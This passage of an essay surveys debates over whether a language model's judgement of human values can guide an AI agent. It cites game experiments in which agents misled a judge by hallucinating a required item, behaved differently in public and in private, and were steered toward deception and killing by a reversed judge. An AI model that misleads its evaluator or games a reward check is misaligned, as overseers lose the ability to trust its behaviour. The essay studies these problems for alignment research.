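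Another comment raised a harder version of the problem, which is that an agent can more easily reach a goal such as "ensure human flourishing" if the meaning of the words can shift. A reader replied that this happens only if the agent controls how the words are interpreted, so a separate judge would prevent it. But an agent can also mislead a separate judge, much as Motif's agents satisfied a check for the oracle by hallucinating one. A judge with better knowledge is harder to mislead, but the agent still has an incentive to try.

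Armstrong's other condition is that somebody has to extend these concepts to situations that no text describes. The optimistic reply is that concepts such as "human" mark real divisions in the world, so a model that has learned them from ordinary cases will apply them correctly to new ones. This is plausible for many cases, but less so for a detailed computer simulation of somebody's brain, because people could know all the facts and still disagree about whether it counts as human. Yudkowsky added that the ideas most worth building into a very powerful system, such as having little impact on the world, aren't part of everyday life and so don't appear in the training text. A reader replied that people do write about them, and that a model's understanding could at least serve as a first approximation.

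An agent may also fail to generalise from its judge's assessments. Whittingham gives the example of a robot that has learned not to run over cats and then encounters a dog. The judge would rate running over the dog as undesirable, but it may no longer be supervising the robot by then. Whittingham suggests having the judge assess the predicted outcome of each action before the robot takes it. This would require an accurate model of the robot's surroundings, and building one for the real world is an unsolved problem.

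What people write may also differ from what they would choose. One commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that text rarely explains a person's behaviour by their goals, and that such explanations are often wrong or incomplete because goals are hard to describe. People describe behaviour more accurately. The commenter therefore suggested instead having the model predict what somebody with a given goal would do, then looking for goals whose predicted behaviour matches what people actually do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the model would serve as the planner p, and the search would be for the reward function R.

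Better models and more data could make a language model's judgement a better stand-in for human values, but only up to a point. Someone may write that they want to stop smoking and then buy cigarettes. A model that is given both facts, and can predict the next purchase perfectly, still can't determine from those facts whether the statement or the purchase should count.

### Objections that more knowledge does not answer

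A judge applies whatever standard its prompt sets. In Motif, an instruction to prefer combat led the judge to treat attacks on a pet as desirable. This is partly a strength, since describing the setting in the prompt made Wang's agent behave differently in public and in private. But the prompt can also change the standard by accident. When Whittingham asked whether the robot's actions "violate human values" instead of whether they "align" with them, GPT-4o-mini found violations in nearly every attempt, and the answers were useless for training.

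People can change the standard deliberately too. Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the sign of their judges and applied them to agents that had learned to avoid harm. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of agents trained only for points. They present this flexibility as useful in case an earlier designer had chosen the wrong values. But a model that recognises harm more accurately is equally good at steering an agent towards it, so whether that accuracy protects people depends on the intentions of whoever writes the prompt.

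The term "human values" also doesn't specify whose values count. Whittingham appeals to the basic values that nearly everyone shares, and Barnett asks only for judgement roughly as good as an ordinary person's. Both replies work for the cat and for the mother in the building, but less well where ordinary people disagree, as the crowdworkers did about scenes from adventure games. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data all lean heavily towards Western norms.

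The choice of people who give feedback also affects what a model expresses. A reader repeated Armstrong's chess prompts with two versions of GPT-3. The version trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original gave many creative but unhelpful ones. The reader noted that the company could have collected that feedback from different people or with different instructions. Another reader suggested looking for changes that everyone can accept, which would avoid choosing between people, but lockdown rules are unlikely to be among them. A better model could describe the disagreement more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about it.

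The sharpest dispute is about the difference between knowing what people value and pursuing it. Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In a preface he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explains that the essay is about how much has to go into an AI's goals. Humans are an example of the gap, since we understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and we use contraception anyway.

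Barnett replied that he had not disputed this claim. He had argued instead that specifying values and getting an AI to pursue them were two problems, that MIRI had treated both as hard, and that the first now looked easier. A participant in the discussion restated the disagreement as follows. If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up pursuing them by chance. But if a language model already contains a good description of them, a designer only has to refer to that description, and the instruction "ask the model what is good" is very short.

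Another participant objected that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good is equally short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the system could follow the system's reasoning and comment on every step. That addresses speed and context, but the system still has to act on the advice.

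Some participants questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and sharing them. Since a reward model often starts as a copy of a language model, they asked how anyone could know that the model only predicts those preferences. One participant thought that current models do care about our preferences, and raised the more testable question of whether a much more powerful system would still care in new situations and under strong pressure to achieve something else.

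The game experiments can't show whether the judgement can stand in for human values, because in most of them one system contains the knowledge of human values and another acts. Whittingham's robot received a grid marking the positions of the robot, the fruit and the cat, with no information about what a cat is or why anyone would mind its death. It went around the cat because the other route had stopped earning a reward. A robot that understood cats could have learned the same detour for the same reason, and would have behaved identically in training.
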